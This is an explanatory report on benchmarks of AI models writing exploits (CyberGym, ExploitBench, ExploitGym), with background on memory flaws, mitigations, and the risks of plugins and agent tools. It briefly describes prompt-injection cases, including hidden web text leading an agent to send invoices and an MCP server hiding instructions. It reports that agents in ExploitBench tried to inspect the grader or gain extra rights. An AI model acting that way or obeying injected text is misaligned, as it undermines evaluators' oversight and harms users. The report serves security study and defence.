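# AI models that write exploits: reading the benchmarks, defensive use, and the risk to plugins and tools

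## Vulnerabilities, exploits, plugins and permission checks

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software's rules forbid, such as reading another customer's records or running a program on someone else's machine. An exploit is an input or a small program that uses the flaw to do this. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits have long been work for specialists, but large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do a good part of it. They usually work as agents, which means that software around the model, called the harness, lets it run commands, read the results and try again.

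Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, but *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) points out that public debate about these models often conflates them. A model can be good at spotting suspicious code and still fail to exploit it, because turning a programming mistake into a successful attack takes further steps, which depend heavily on the type of mistake.

### From a bug to code execution

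The largest public tests of AI exploit-writing use memory flaws. A running program stores its data in numbered memory cells, and near that data it stores addresses that determine which instruction runs next. A memory flaw lets outside input read or write cells it should never reach.

The post *The V8 Sandbox* gives an invented example of a vulnerability in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A function walks through a list and replaces some of the entries. At each position, it checks that the position exists, converts the entry there into a number, and then writes any replacement. JavaScript lets a web page supply its own conversion routine, and a hostile page can supply one that shortens the list after the check. The function then writes to a position that no longer belongs to the list.

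One more check just before the write would remove the bug, and a memory-safe language such as Rust would normally add that check by itself. For V8, this protection is incomplete. To run pages quickly, the engine uses a just-in-time compiler to translate JavaScript into machine code as the page runs, and the compiler can wrongly conclude that the check is unnecessary. Rewriting the compiler in Rust would not help, because the bad access happens in the code that the compiler produces. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (Bars, Bernhard and colleagues, 2025) states that such mistakes are also not addressed by memory tagging, where the processor checks a label on each access, or by control-flow integrity, which limits the jumps a program may make. According to the V8 developers, roughly half of the V8 bugs that people found and exploited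 in the past affected a compiler.

The effect of the stray write depends on where it lands, but often the program crashes. An input that reliably causes the crash is a proof of concept, which shows that the vulnerability is real without giving anyone control. Testers make such failures easier to see by building the program with sanitizers, which are added checks that stop the program at the first bad memory access and print a report. The crash alone is of little use to an attacker, because here it only closes a browser tab.

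To get further, the attacker has to control what the stray write changes. Suppose it lands on an object that stores the address and size of a block of data. Altering those two values would let the page read and write wherever it liked in the program's memory. Security researchers call a partial power of this kind a primitive, and two mitigations (general defences that make flaws harder to exploit without removing them) stand in the way of getting or using one:

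- The V8 sandbox replaces raw addresses in the engine's own memory with positions inside a reserved region, or with entries in a protected table, so that a corrupted value still cannot point outside. The attacker now needs a second flaw, in the sandbox itself. The V8 developers put the cost in speed at about 1% or less.
- Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) places code and data at different addresses each time the program starts. Even an attacker who can write anywhere must first learn where anything is, usually by building a read primitive that leaks an address.

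The last step is code execution, in which the target runs instructions of the attacker's choice. The attacker gets there by changing something that decides what the processor does next, such as a function's return address, which records where to resume when the function ends. A stack canary is a secret value that the program keeps beside the return address and checks before using that address, so the program stops if an overflow has changed the canary. Operating systems also prevent data in memory from being run as code, so attackers string together fragments of code already present in the program. Code execution inside a browser page still doesn't give the attacker control of the computer, because Chrome confines the process that displays the page in an outer sandbox. Escaping that sandbox usually takes another flaw, perhaps in the operating system's kernel.

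These protections make an attack harder but not impossible. *SoK* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013), a survey of memory attacks, observed that real exploits had defeated every protection then in use. Taking over a browser engine with the mitigations switched on is much harder for a model than crashing it, so a newer test, ExploitBench, scores the stages separately.

### Flaws that corrupt nothing

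Suppose an online shop has a function that exports the customer list. The programmer restricted it to logged-in users but forgot to restrict it to administrators. Any customer with an ordinary account can send the request and receive everyone's addresses.

A missing or incorrect permission check does not corrupt memory. The program runs exactly as written, but the code is wrong. *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations*, a set of course notes from Portland State University, likewise treats access control as a question of policy, of who may do what, and memory corruption as a failure of "the machine model itself". The mitigations described on the previous pages don't help against a policy mistake, because the attacker has no address to guess and no canary to bypass. There are also hardly any intermediate stages, since the first request that succeeds is already the exploit.

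Such flaws are also hard to detect automatically. A sanitizer can flag an access outside a list in any program, but it cannot flag a customer's access to an export page as wrong, since the rule against it may exist only in the programmer's head, in a comment, or in how the neighbouring functions behave. A reader of the code has to infer the rule and then notice that one function breaks it. Language models read code and comments together, which is one reason to expect them to help here.

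The shop confused two checks. Authentication establishes who is calling. For example, a password, key or login cookie shows that the request comes from customer 4,021. Authorization establishes what that caller may do, usually through a role check, which is code that tests whether the caller's role permits an action before the action runs. The shop had authentication but no authorization, so stronger passwords would not have changed the result.

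### Plugins, tools and approval

Role checks matter most where code from many authors shares the same access. A plugin is third-party code that adds a feature to a host program, such as a booking calendar for a website. WordPress, the widely used website software, runs plugins inside the site's own program, with the site's access to the database and user accounts. This is convenient for plugin authors, who can change almost anything they want, but a missing role check in a booking calendar may expose the whole site, and the site's owner may not know who wrote the plugin.

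The close equivalent of a plugin for an AI agent is a tool, a function that the agent can call to do something such as send mail or change a record. A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents, often through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists web browsers, code interpreters, file systems and payment services among the privileged tools that agents use. Many tools act with a key or login that the user has provided. If that key gives access to the whole mailbox, the tool has the same access, even when the task is only to look up a train time.

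With agents, approval is separate from authentication and authorization. It means that a person agrees to a particular action. For example, an agent might read a web page containing hidden text that tells it to forward the user's invoices to a stranger. Authentication succeeds because the mail service receives a valid key, and authorization succeeds because the user's account may send mail. The invoices are sent even though nobody approved sending them. An approval gate holds an action until a person approves it. Chu describes attacks on agents in similar terms, as harm that comes from a combination of authorized actions rather than from any one of them, and gives the example of a malicious MCP server that hides instructions in its tool descriptions.

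Approval cannot replace authorization, though. A confirmation box in an agent's window controls only the actions taken through that window. An attacker can bypass it by sending a request straight to the shop's unprotected export function.

### Zero-days, N-days and dual use

The danger of a vulnerability also depends on who knows about it and who has installed the fix. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, usually because the maintainers don't know about it. An N-day is public and has a fix, but it persists wherever people haven't installed that fix. Some papers use "one-day" to mean much the same thing. A well-meaning person who finds a zero-day normally tells the maintainers privately, so that they can release a fix before the vulnerability becomes public or at the same time.

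A security patch can reveal the vulnerability it fixes, because comparing the program before and after shows what changed. A new length check in a function, for example, strongly suggests that the old version lacked one. Anyone can read the changes in open-source code; for other software, specialists compare the program files. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark described below, notes that attackers have routinely worked backwards from patches for years. Maintainers can hardly avoid this, since they have to publish a fix for users to install it. They rely on users updating before attackers can turn the patch into an exploit, and a model that writes the exploit in hours makes that less likely.

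A maintainer may want the same exploit as an attacker. Projects receive many reports of possible flaws, some of them mistaken, and a crash alone often doesn't show how serious a flaw is. A working exploit is dual-use because it proves to a maintainer that the flaw is serious, but an attacker can use the same file. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) lists deciding which patches to make first and testing whether mitigations hold among the defensive uses, and cheaper attacks by less skilled people among the offensive ones. Epoch AI reports that the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and the internet company Cloudflare both remarked on how few false alarms came from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic developed and released only to selected organisations in April 2026. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at writing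 exploits, which lets it test whether a suspected flaw is real.

A maintainer can often repair a flaw after seeing only a proof of concept, whereas an attacker needs a whole exploit chain that works against a real target's defences. But the defender has to fix every flaw that could start such a chain, because one working chain is enough for the attacker.

### How researchers measured the skill before 2026

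Later models have far exceeded the scores in this part, but these scores matter because people still use the tests and quote the results.

The early tests were capture-the-flag puzzles, a format from hacking competitions. The organisers build a small system with a deliberate flaw and hide a string of text, called the flag, behind it. Anyone who produces the flag must have broken in, so scoring is simple and hard to dispute. Cybench, a well-known set, took 40 of these puzzles from four competitions. However, the puzzles are small and, unlike real software, designed to be solvable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also used capture-the-flag puzzles. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a series of progressively harder tests since 2023.

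In the much-quoted paper *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 public flaws in real software, most of them in web applications and three in WordPress plugins. They gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a browser, a command line, web search and each flaw's entry in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws, while nine other models and two standard scanning programs exploited none.

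The 87% counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts succeeded; the average attempt succeeded 40% of the time. Without the CVE description, the figure fell to 7%, or one flaw out of 15. GPT-4 still identified the right vulnerability in a third of those cases, but it could exploit only one of the vulnerabilities it found. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after the model's training data ended, and GPT-4 exploited nine of them, which reduces the worry about contamination, where a test's answers were already in the training data. With so few flaws, each one moves the score by almost seven points. The result was good evidence that a model could use a public description to build a working attack on ordinary web software. It had little bearing on memory flaws behind modern mitigations, since the set contained almost none.

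CyberGym (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 memory flaws from 188 open-source projects, all found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs large amounts of random input to make them fail. In the main task, the agent gets the unpatched source code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write a proof of concept. It passes if its input crashes the version before the patch but not the version after it. That rule is easy to apply, needs no human judge, and appears to identify the right flaw. Early scores were low: Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9%, and GPT-5 solved 22.0% with extended reasoning and 7.7% without it. The agents also found zero-days, which the task did not ask for.

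Within about a year, CyberGym scores had bunched near the top. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) reports a score of 85.3% for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview to have essentially saturated the test. Other tests have also saturated quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University's annual AI Index that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months".

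When models score close to the maximum, defects in the test begin to matter as much as differences between models. Ding and Wu compared each CyberGym task with the original crash report and found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks, or 22.4%. In 205 of these, the "fixed" version still contains a flaw that matches the description, so a correct answer may crash both versions and be marked as a failure. In 110, the description and the patch together indicate a different flaw from the one in the crash report.

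The pass rule also accepts inputs that trigger the wrong flaw. The fixed version often contains several repairs, and an input that hits any of the repaired flaws passes. In one task, based on the text-drawing library HarfBuzz, the target flaw was in the code that reads one kind of font table, but GLM-5.3 passed by crashing the code that reads another. When Ding and Wu required the right flaw, GLM-5.3's score dropped from 85.3% to 78.8%. The size of the drop is provisional, because a language model made many of these judgements and they still need independent checking. Even a drop half that size could reorder models that are a few points apart.

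Better task materials would fix some of this, but a crash is still only the first stage in getting from a bug to code execution. Two models that can both cause a crash nearly every time get nearly the same score, even if one is much better at the later stages. This happened in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked about equal on several established tests, and some commentators concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI found a clear gap in exploit-writing once it could include ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which give the agent a known flaw and measure how far it can exploit it.

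## ExploitBench: how far models get from a bug to code execution

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how many of the steps from a known bug to code execution an AI agent can complete. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University released it in May 2026 with 41 vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent receives the existing patch for each vulnerability, but the usual mitigations, including the V8 sandbox, stay on. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached code execution on 18 of the 41, while eight publicly available models reached it on none under the same conditions. Newer models have since surpassed these results, but the results still show at which step an attempt fails.

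### The task

In *Real exploitation is a ladder*, the page with the test's public leaderboard, Lee and Brumley explain that they started from the V8 security team's list of bugs that people had exploited in hacking contests or real attacks. Every flaw in the set is therefore exploitable, whereas an ordinary list of bug reports would also include many that can't be exploited. Lee and Brumley left out any flaw that only a complete browser can reach, because the test runs V8 by itself in a small program called d8.

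Like an attacker with an N-day, the agent gets the source code of the vulnerable version, the patch, a short description of the flaw, and working copies of V8 from before and after the fix. It can run commands, rebuild V8 with changes and use a debugger, but it has no internet access. It does not get an input that crashes the program, although many V8 patches include a small test that triggers the bug.

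A run lasts at most 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley set no limit on time or money, because a time limit would penalise models whose providers are slow that day, and a cost limit would penalise expensive models, since prices in the group differ about tenfold. Each model gets three runs at each flaw and is credited with a capability if it achieves it in any of them.

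The main results come from running every model in the same plain harness. Lee and Brumley also ran every model with automatic reminders to keep going, and ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's own software for coding agents.

### Sixteen capabilities in five tiers

The test divides exploitation into 16 capabilities and groups them into five tiers, with Tier 1 at the top.

| Tier | Capabilities | What the agent has to demonstrate |
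|---|---|---|
| 5: coverage | 2 | Run the function, and the exact lines, that the patch changed |
| 4: reproduction | 3 | Make the vulnerable version end differently from the fixed one, trigger a sanitizer report, or cause a clear crash |
| 3: primitives inside the sandbox | 4 | Learn where V8 keeps an object, make V8 accept chosen data as an object, and read and write memory within the sandbox |
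| 2: primitives outside the sandbox | 5 | Leak three kinds of address that ASLR hides, and read and write anywhere in the program's memory |
| 1: full control | 2 | Send the processor to a chosen address, and run code of the agent's choice |

Coverage takes little skill here because the patch shows which lines to reach. Reproduction corresponds to the proof of concept required in CyberGym. The patch is usually little help with the later step of escaping the sandbox, because it fixes only the original bug.

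The tiers also correspond to how urgently defenders react, as Brumley describes in an article for Bugcrowd, a security company where he also works. A security team that sees a crash typically files a report and asks for a fix, but not at high priority. Once an attacker can read or write anywhere in memory, the fix becomes a high priority, though it may not need an unscheduled update. If an exploit gives full control, defenders generally recommend patching immediately.

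### How the grader tests a claim

A model's claim that it can read any memory address may be mistaken or based on faked evidence. Some other tests use a second language model to judge such claims. Lee and Brumley instead built the checks into V8's test program.

To test whether an agent's script can read memory, the grader puts a random number at a location outside the sandbox, gives the script that location, and checks whether it returns the right number. To test writing, the grader checks that the script changed the right cell to the right value. The script can't pass by printing a convincing answer on the screen, because the grader reports its results through a separate channel. The grader runs three rounds, each with new numbers and a different memory layout, and the agent gets credit only if the script succeeds in all three. A script that contains an address from an earlier round will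 fail.

The check for code execution is similar. The exploit must make the operating system perform a harmless action that JavaScript cannot request, and it must include random text that changes every round. An exploit can do this only by running instructions the attacker chose.

Lee and Brumley's automatic audit of 615 runs showed that these precautions were needed. It found 429 submitted scripts containing a fixed memory address that the models had either leaked once or guessed, and none of these scripts earned credit. In 19 other findings, agents tried to inspect the grader or gain extra rights on the test machine, but the container's permissions stopped them.

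The checks are weaker at showing whether the agent used the intended bug, a problem CyberGym also had. Lee and Brumley consider their grading aligned with the intended bug by design, but the checks for primitives run on the vulnerable version of V8, and an old version may well contain other flaws. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the agent gained the capability, but somewhat weaker evidence that it used the intended bug to do so.

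### Where the models stopped

The next table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in at least one of its three runs with the common harness. It omits coverage (reaching the patched code) because all nine models achieved it on at least 38 flaws.

| Model | Reproduction | Primitives inside the sandbox | Primitives outside the sandbox | Code execution | Mean cost per run |
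|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $203.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $29.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35.45 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5.41 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6.49 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

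Kimi, GLM, MiniMax and Haiku triggered some of the bugs but rarely built a primitive from them. GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and Gemini built primitives on 10 to 16 bugs but almost never got past the sandbox. A test that counted only crashes would show Mythos Preview moderately ahead of GPT-5.5, 37 to 27, but the gap is much wider outside the sandbox, at 21 to 2.

Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the test, also failed on more flaws at the sandbox than at any other stage. It had primitives inside the sandbox on 35 flaws and escaped on 21 (60%). It then achieved code execution on 18 of those 21. Lee and Brumley put its chance of escaping the sandbox at close to 1, but they calculate this only over the 21 flaws where it did escape.

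On the flaws it fully exploited, Mythos Preview typically had its first primitives within about 40 turns and code execution between turns 110 and 200. It spent most of the time on the last two steps.

The public models' results depended heavily on the type of flaw. They did best on type confusions in WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. A type confusion makes the program treat one kind of object as another. Such a bug breaks few rules, and the relevant code sits close together, so a model can work through it using the patch. Bugs in the just-in-time compiler are harder because the model has to follow several rounds of optimisation and get the timing of compilation right. They also seldom cause a crash, because the compiler produces wrong code that may run without any memory error a sanitizer could report. According to Lee and Brumley, no public model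 got a primitive from a compiler bug.

ExploitBench concludes that the type of flaw largely stopped mattering for Mythos Preview. The model's 18 successes include six WebAssembly type confusions and three bugs in or around the compiler. The other nine belong to what the paper calls a historical cohort, which isn't a type of flaw, so the conclusion rests on fewer than 18 cases.

Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, also read the Mythos Preview transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* quotes him as saying the model worked like a "fairly competent" researcher of browser engines. His best example is CVE-2023-6702, a flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview used a more reliable method that Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had privately discussed but rejected as too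 complex. Lee knew of no public information on the technique, so the result is hard to explain as memorisation.

The grader did not record code execution in either of two other cases that Brumley highlights, though both may well be new work. He credits Mythos Preview with the first exploit for CVE-2024-7965 on x86-64, the processor type in most PCs, but the model's best result on the leaderboard is memory access outside the sandbox, without full control. He also cites CVE-2024-0519, which has no public exploit, as evidence against memorisation. The model's best result there is primitives inside the sandbox.

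### Coaching and the vendor's harness

Some models stopped long before their 300 turns were up, so Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders, called nudges, in a separate set of runs. The agent gets a nudge when it has submitted nothing to the grader for 50 turns, when it has used three quarters of its budget, and when it tries to quit early. The nudges contain no hints about the flaw.

With them, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, and Kimi K2.6 did so on three instead of none. GPT-5.5 could apparently do more than it had shown, and some of its earlier failures came from stopping or not testing its work.

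Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8. Failed connections to the model's service explain at least part of the drop, since they became about three times as common in these runs and ended many of them early. Gemini also reached the patched code on only 29 flaws, down from 40, although the patch makes that step easy. Runs ending early explain this second drop better than a loss of skill does. Some of the drop from 16 to 8 may also come from Gemini handling interruption badly.

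Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox on 27 flaws with nudges and 21 without, but reached code execution on 16 with nudges and 18 without. With three runs per flaw, the difference of two in code execution could easily be chance.

The third comparison replaced the common harness with Codex, for GPT-5.5 only. The model built primitives inside the sandbox on 20 flaws and reached code execution on one, CVE-2024-2887, for $17.80. In the common harness, one run on that flaw had achieved 15 of the 16 capabilities, all but code execution. The average cost per run fell from $51 to $10. Lee and Brumley conclude that a vendor's harness saves time and money but adds little capability, since Codex let GPT-5.5 reach code execution on only one more flaw, while Mythos Preview was ahead by 18.

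The leaderboard makes that conclusion look too strong. It includes a combination missing from the paper, Codex with nudges. In this setting GPT-5.5 reached code execution on two flaws, CVE-2024-2887 and CVE-2024-1939, and got outside the sandbox on ten, compared with two for the same model in the common harness. A run still cost only about $25. The common-harness result alone would have badly understated what attackers could do with GPT-5.5 in May 2026.

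It also explains why published accounts appear to disagree about GPT-5.5. The paper reports that the model reached code execution on one flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the results, reports two, a figure taken from the leaderboard, and adds that this took a proprietary scaffold, meaning Codex. AppSec Adventures' short blog note *ExploitBench* (2026) already listed both successes on 18 May, three days after the date on the paper.

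Brumley's article for Bugcrowd states that GPT-5.5 got past the V8 sandbox on around 50% of vulnerabilities, which differs from the figures in both other sources. The best result on the leaderboard is ten of 41, or 24%. The 50% may refer to the 22 vulnerabilities (54%) on which the model built primitives inside the sandbox.

The Decoder suggests that a larger budget might have closed the gap between the two models, because the full set of nudged Mythos Preview runs cost about $36,400 and the nudged Codex runs about $3,100. Lee and Brumley disagree because failed runs ended with very different numbers of turns left, whereas a shortage of turns would have made them cluster at the limit. Their argument about the number of turns is fair, but the Codex results show that how a model uses its turns also matters, so some of the gap came from the harness. Still, GPT-5.5 reached only two flaws in its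 best tested setting, while Mythos Preview reached 18 without its vendor's software.

### One model, several scores

Mythos Preview has at least four defensible scores on ExploitBench, all from the same few weeks:

- 18 of 41 flaws, or 44%, is the share with code execution in the common harness.
- 21 of 41, or 51%, also counts flaws that it exploited only with nudges.
- A mean of 9.90 out of 16 capabilities, or 62%, is the average over all nudged runs.
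- The leaderboard's headline figure for the nudged runs is 69%, apparently because it counts each capability that any of the three runs achieved.

The total of 21 flaws combines runs with and without nudges. The model succeeded on 13 flaws in both settings, five only without nudges and three only with them. That makes 18 without nudges and 16 with them, so the nudges did not raise the number from 18 to 21. Pooling the settings gives the model six attempts per flaw instead of three. Cheng and colleagues state that they combined the two settings, but The Decoder presents the 21 flaws and the mean of 9.90 as results of one setting, and describes the automatic nudges as human hints.

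The mean is higher than the share of flaws exploited because it counts partial progress. Claude Haiku 4.5, which never built a primitive, averages about 2.1 capabilities out of 16, or 13%, mostly for running the lines the patch pointed to. A mean of 62% therefore doesn't imply code execution on 62% of flaws. Epoch AI charts the mean, which makes sense for comparing models that are far from finishing an exploit, but it shouldn't be used to estimate how often an attack would succeed.

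All the counts of flaws are also best-of-three scores, so a model gets credit for a flaw if it succeeds in any of three runs. If the runs are independent, a model with a 50% chance of exploiting a flaw in one run has a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of failing all three, so it gets credit 87.5% of the time. A model with a 10% chance per run gets credit 27% of the time. With six runs, these figures rise to 98% and 47%.

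On the 18 flaws that Mythos Preview exploited in the common harness, the median was two successful runs out of three. If the average success rate was about the same, a single run through the whole set would have reached code execution on roughly 12 flaws, or 29% of the set.

Best-of-three is a reasonable measure for an attacker with a private copy of the target, because failed attempts cost money but alert nobody, and one working exploit is enough. The three rounds of grading separately show that a finished exploit works repeatedly on the test build, even if the model needed several runs to write it. Best-of-three is misleading when people compare it with a single-attempt score from another test or multiply it by the price of one run.

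LLM Stats lists Anthropic's later Claude Fable 5 at 78% on *ExploitBench* and describes the figure as the share of challenges in which the model captured the target. However, the column's name, "Cap%", suggests a share of capabilities. If so, the score should be compared with the 69% for Mythos Preview, which gives an improvement of nine points, rather than with the 44%, which would give 34. The tasks may also have changed, since a later repackaging of *ExploitBench* for the testing framework Inspect AI uses "hardened" versions of the 41 environments.

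The sources also disagree about who ran the tests. The paper states that Anthropic supplied free access but had no involvement in the measurements. According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic ran all the Claude models and passed the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Automatic grading makes it hard to fake a success, so the disagreement is unlikely to change the main result. But outsiders cannot check the runs that matter most, because the published transcripts cover only the public models. Bugcrowd also has a commercial interest, because it sells cybersecurity training environments to AI developers.

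### What an exploit cost

Mythos Preview was by far the most expensive model, at about $204 per run in the common harness. On the flaws where it reached code execution, a run typically cost about $220, with a range of $72 to $360, according to the leaderboard. These are estimates based on prices in Project Glasswing, the restricted-access programme through which Anthropic offered the model, not actual bills.

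A price per run doesn't account for how many runs fail. Mythos Preview's 123 runs in the common harness cost $25,083 and produced exploits for 18 flaws, or about $1,400 per flaw. GPT-5.5 in Codex with nudges cost $3,075 for two flaws, or about $1,500 each. The Decoder correctly observed that GPT-5.5 was twelve times cheaper for the whole test, but the two models cost about the same per exploited flaw. This comparison is rough because GPT-5.5 exploited only two flaws, and spending more wouldn't necessarily produce further exploits at the same price. Both flaws were among the easier ones, and Mythos Preview exploited them too.

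Brumley writes that learning to get from a crash to full control typically takes years of specialised training. Google's v8CTF programme pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a known V8 flaw against the version then in use. The model's part of the work costs $1,400, about a seventh of that reward, but someone still has to choose the flaw, set up the test environment and adapt the exploit to a real target.

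### From the test to a real attack

Code execution in ExploitBench means control of the V8 process. Cheng and colleagues compare this to taking over a single tab in Chrome. The test does not include escaping Chrome's outer sandbox.

The test also leaves out some of the work before and after the exploit. The agent doesn't have to find the bug, because it gets the patch. It knows the exact version of V8 it will attack, while people browsing the web use many versions. It doesn't have to evade security software, keep its access after the tab closes or carry a harmful payload. For these reasons, Lee and Brumley warn against reading the scores as a rate of successful attacks.

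Results from V8 also do not transfer directly to other software. Brumley expects that public models could already exploit programs with fewer layers of defence. This is plausible, since the sandbox stopped the better public models, but ExploitBench includes no such programs, so it does not test this. The benchmark is also so small that a single flaw moves the score by 2.4 points, and it has no hidden set of flaws to check for contamination.

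Lee and Brumley suggest that defenders use the tiers to decide which bugs to fix first. If a model gets from a newly reported bug to code execution, the maintainers have good reason to fix that bug first. But a model's failure to get that far is not a good reason to give a bug lower priority. People had exploited all 41 of these flaws before the test began, yet Mythos Preview failed to reach code execution on 20 of them, even with both sets of runs combined.

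## ExploitGym: 898 known bugs, with and without standard defences

ExploitGym gives an AI agent a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and the agent has to turn them into code execution. The test has 898 flaws, more than twenty times as many as ExploitBench, and covers ordinary programs and the Linux kernel as well as V8. In the May 2026 results, with the standard mitigations switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. With the mitigations on, Mythos Preview could exploit only 45 of its 157 flaws, and GPT-5.5 only 21 of its 120.

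### The task

Wang and colleagues work at three American universities, a Max Planck institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The academics designed the test. The companies commented on the design, gave access to their models and helped with some of the runs. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 itself.

In ExploitGym, the agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and a proof of concept that triggers it. By default it does not get the patch, whereas ExploitBench supplies the patch but no triggering input. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) calls ExploitBench the harder of the two, because the agent has less information about the flaw and because protections such as the V8 sandbox stay on.

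The agent succeeds by fetching a flag, as in a capture-the-flag puzzle. In the ordinary-program tasks, the target runs under an account with almost no rights, and a small helper program on the same machine can read the flag. The agent can reach the target only through the target's normal input, so it has to take over the target before it can start the helper. The V8 tasks work much the same way. Wang and colleagues removed the functions that would have let a script run system commands directly. In the kernel tasks, the agent already controls a confined process on a virtual machine and needs kernel privileges to read the disk that holds the flag.

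| Target | Flaws | Source of the flaws | Mitigations under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 161 open-source projects, mostly through CyberGym | ASLR, stack canaries |
| V8 | 185 | Reports by Google's automatic tester and by people | ASLR, V8 sandbox |
| Linux kernel | 193 | Google's kernelCTF contest and the automatic tester syzbot | Randomised kernel address, limits on user namespaces |

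The ordinary programs include FFmpeg, which processes video, and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all of them without sanitizers, because sanitizers would have made an exploit impossible.

Each model gets one attempt at each flaw, lasting at most two hours, usually in its developer's own harness. There is no partial credit, so an agent that can read and write anywhere in memory but never runs its own code scores the same as one that got no further than the crash.

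A captured flag proves that the agent executed code, but the agent may not have used the intended flaw. A second AI agent therefore reads the run's log and the finished exploit to decide whether the exploit used that flaw. It also rejects runs that copy a known public exploit. Wang and colleagues tested two such judges against human experts on 58 runs. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, and the one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 56 times. For most models, both judges scored every captured flag, and people settled the disagreements.

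For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, however, only the Claude judge scored the runs. In the comparison with experts, it wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits for unrelated flaws, or 7%, and made no other errors. At the same rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong. Two errors are too few for a reliable correction, but Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is far larger than five successes.

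### Results with the mitigations off

The table shows the successes for each type of target, followed by the total. It then shows flags captured through any flaw, and successes that the model could repeat with mitigations on.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Kernel | Total | Flags by any route | Repeated with mitigations on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 226 | 45 |
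| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 bugs (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13.4%). The two models are much closer here than in ExploitBench's common harness, where Mythos Preview reached code execution on 21 flaws, combining runs with and without nudges, and GPT-5.5 on none. On the kernel, GPT-5.5 did better, with 22 successes to Mythos Preview's 12.

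Wang and colleagues treat success on the kernel as an especially strong sign of skill. All processes share the kernel's memory, so its layout is hard to predict, and many kernel flaws depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control. The agent also learns very little from a crash about what went wrong. No model apart from the top two exploited more than one kernel flaw.

With the mitigations off, V8 was no harder to exploit than ordinary programs for the two best models. Mythos Preview exploited about 21% of the flaws in each group, and GPT-5.5 exploited 14% of those in ordinary programs and 15% of those in V8. ExploitGym describes V8 as substantially harder, and the models did exploit fewer flaws there, but the V8 group is also much smaller.

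The models also succeeded on partly different flaws. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exploited 91, while only Mythos Preview exploited another 56 and only GPT-5.5 another 26. Someone with access to both could exploit noticeably more flaws than with either model alone.

One of GPT-5.4's successes shows how little a proof of concept may reveal about a flaw's severity. Google's automatic tester had reported a V8 flaw in October 2025, after the model's training data ended. The proof of concept crashed only a debugging build. In the normal build, it caused an ordinary, harmless JavaScript error. GPT-5.4 worked out the mistake behind the crash and found a variation that read past the end of an object in the normal build. It extended this to reading any address and finally to code execution. With the mitigations back on, it could no longer achieve code execution.

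GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per task, or about $31,000 for the whole set. That is roughly $260 for each of the 120 exploits. On ExploitBench, the same model cost about $1,500 per exploited flaw even in its best setting.

### Other routes to the flag

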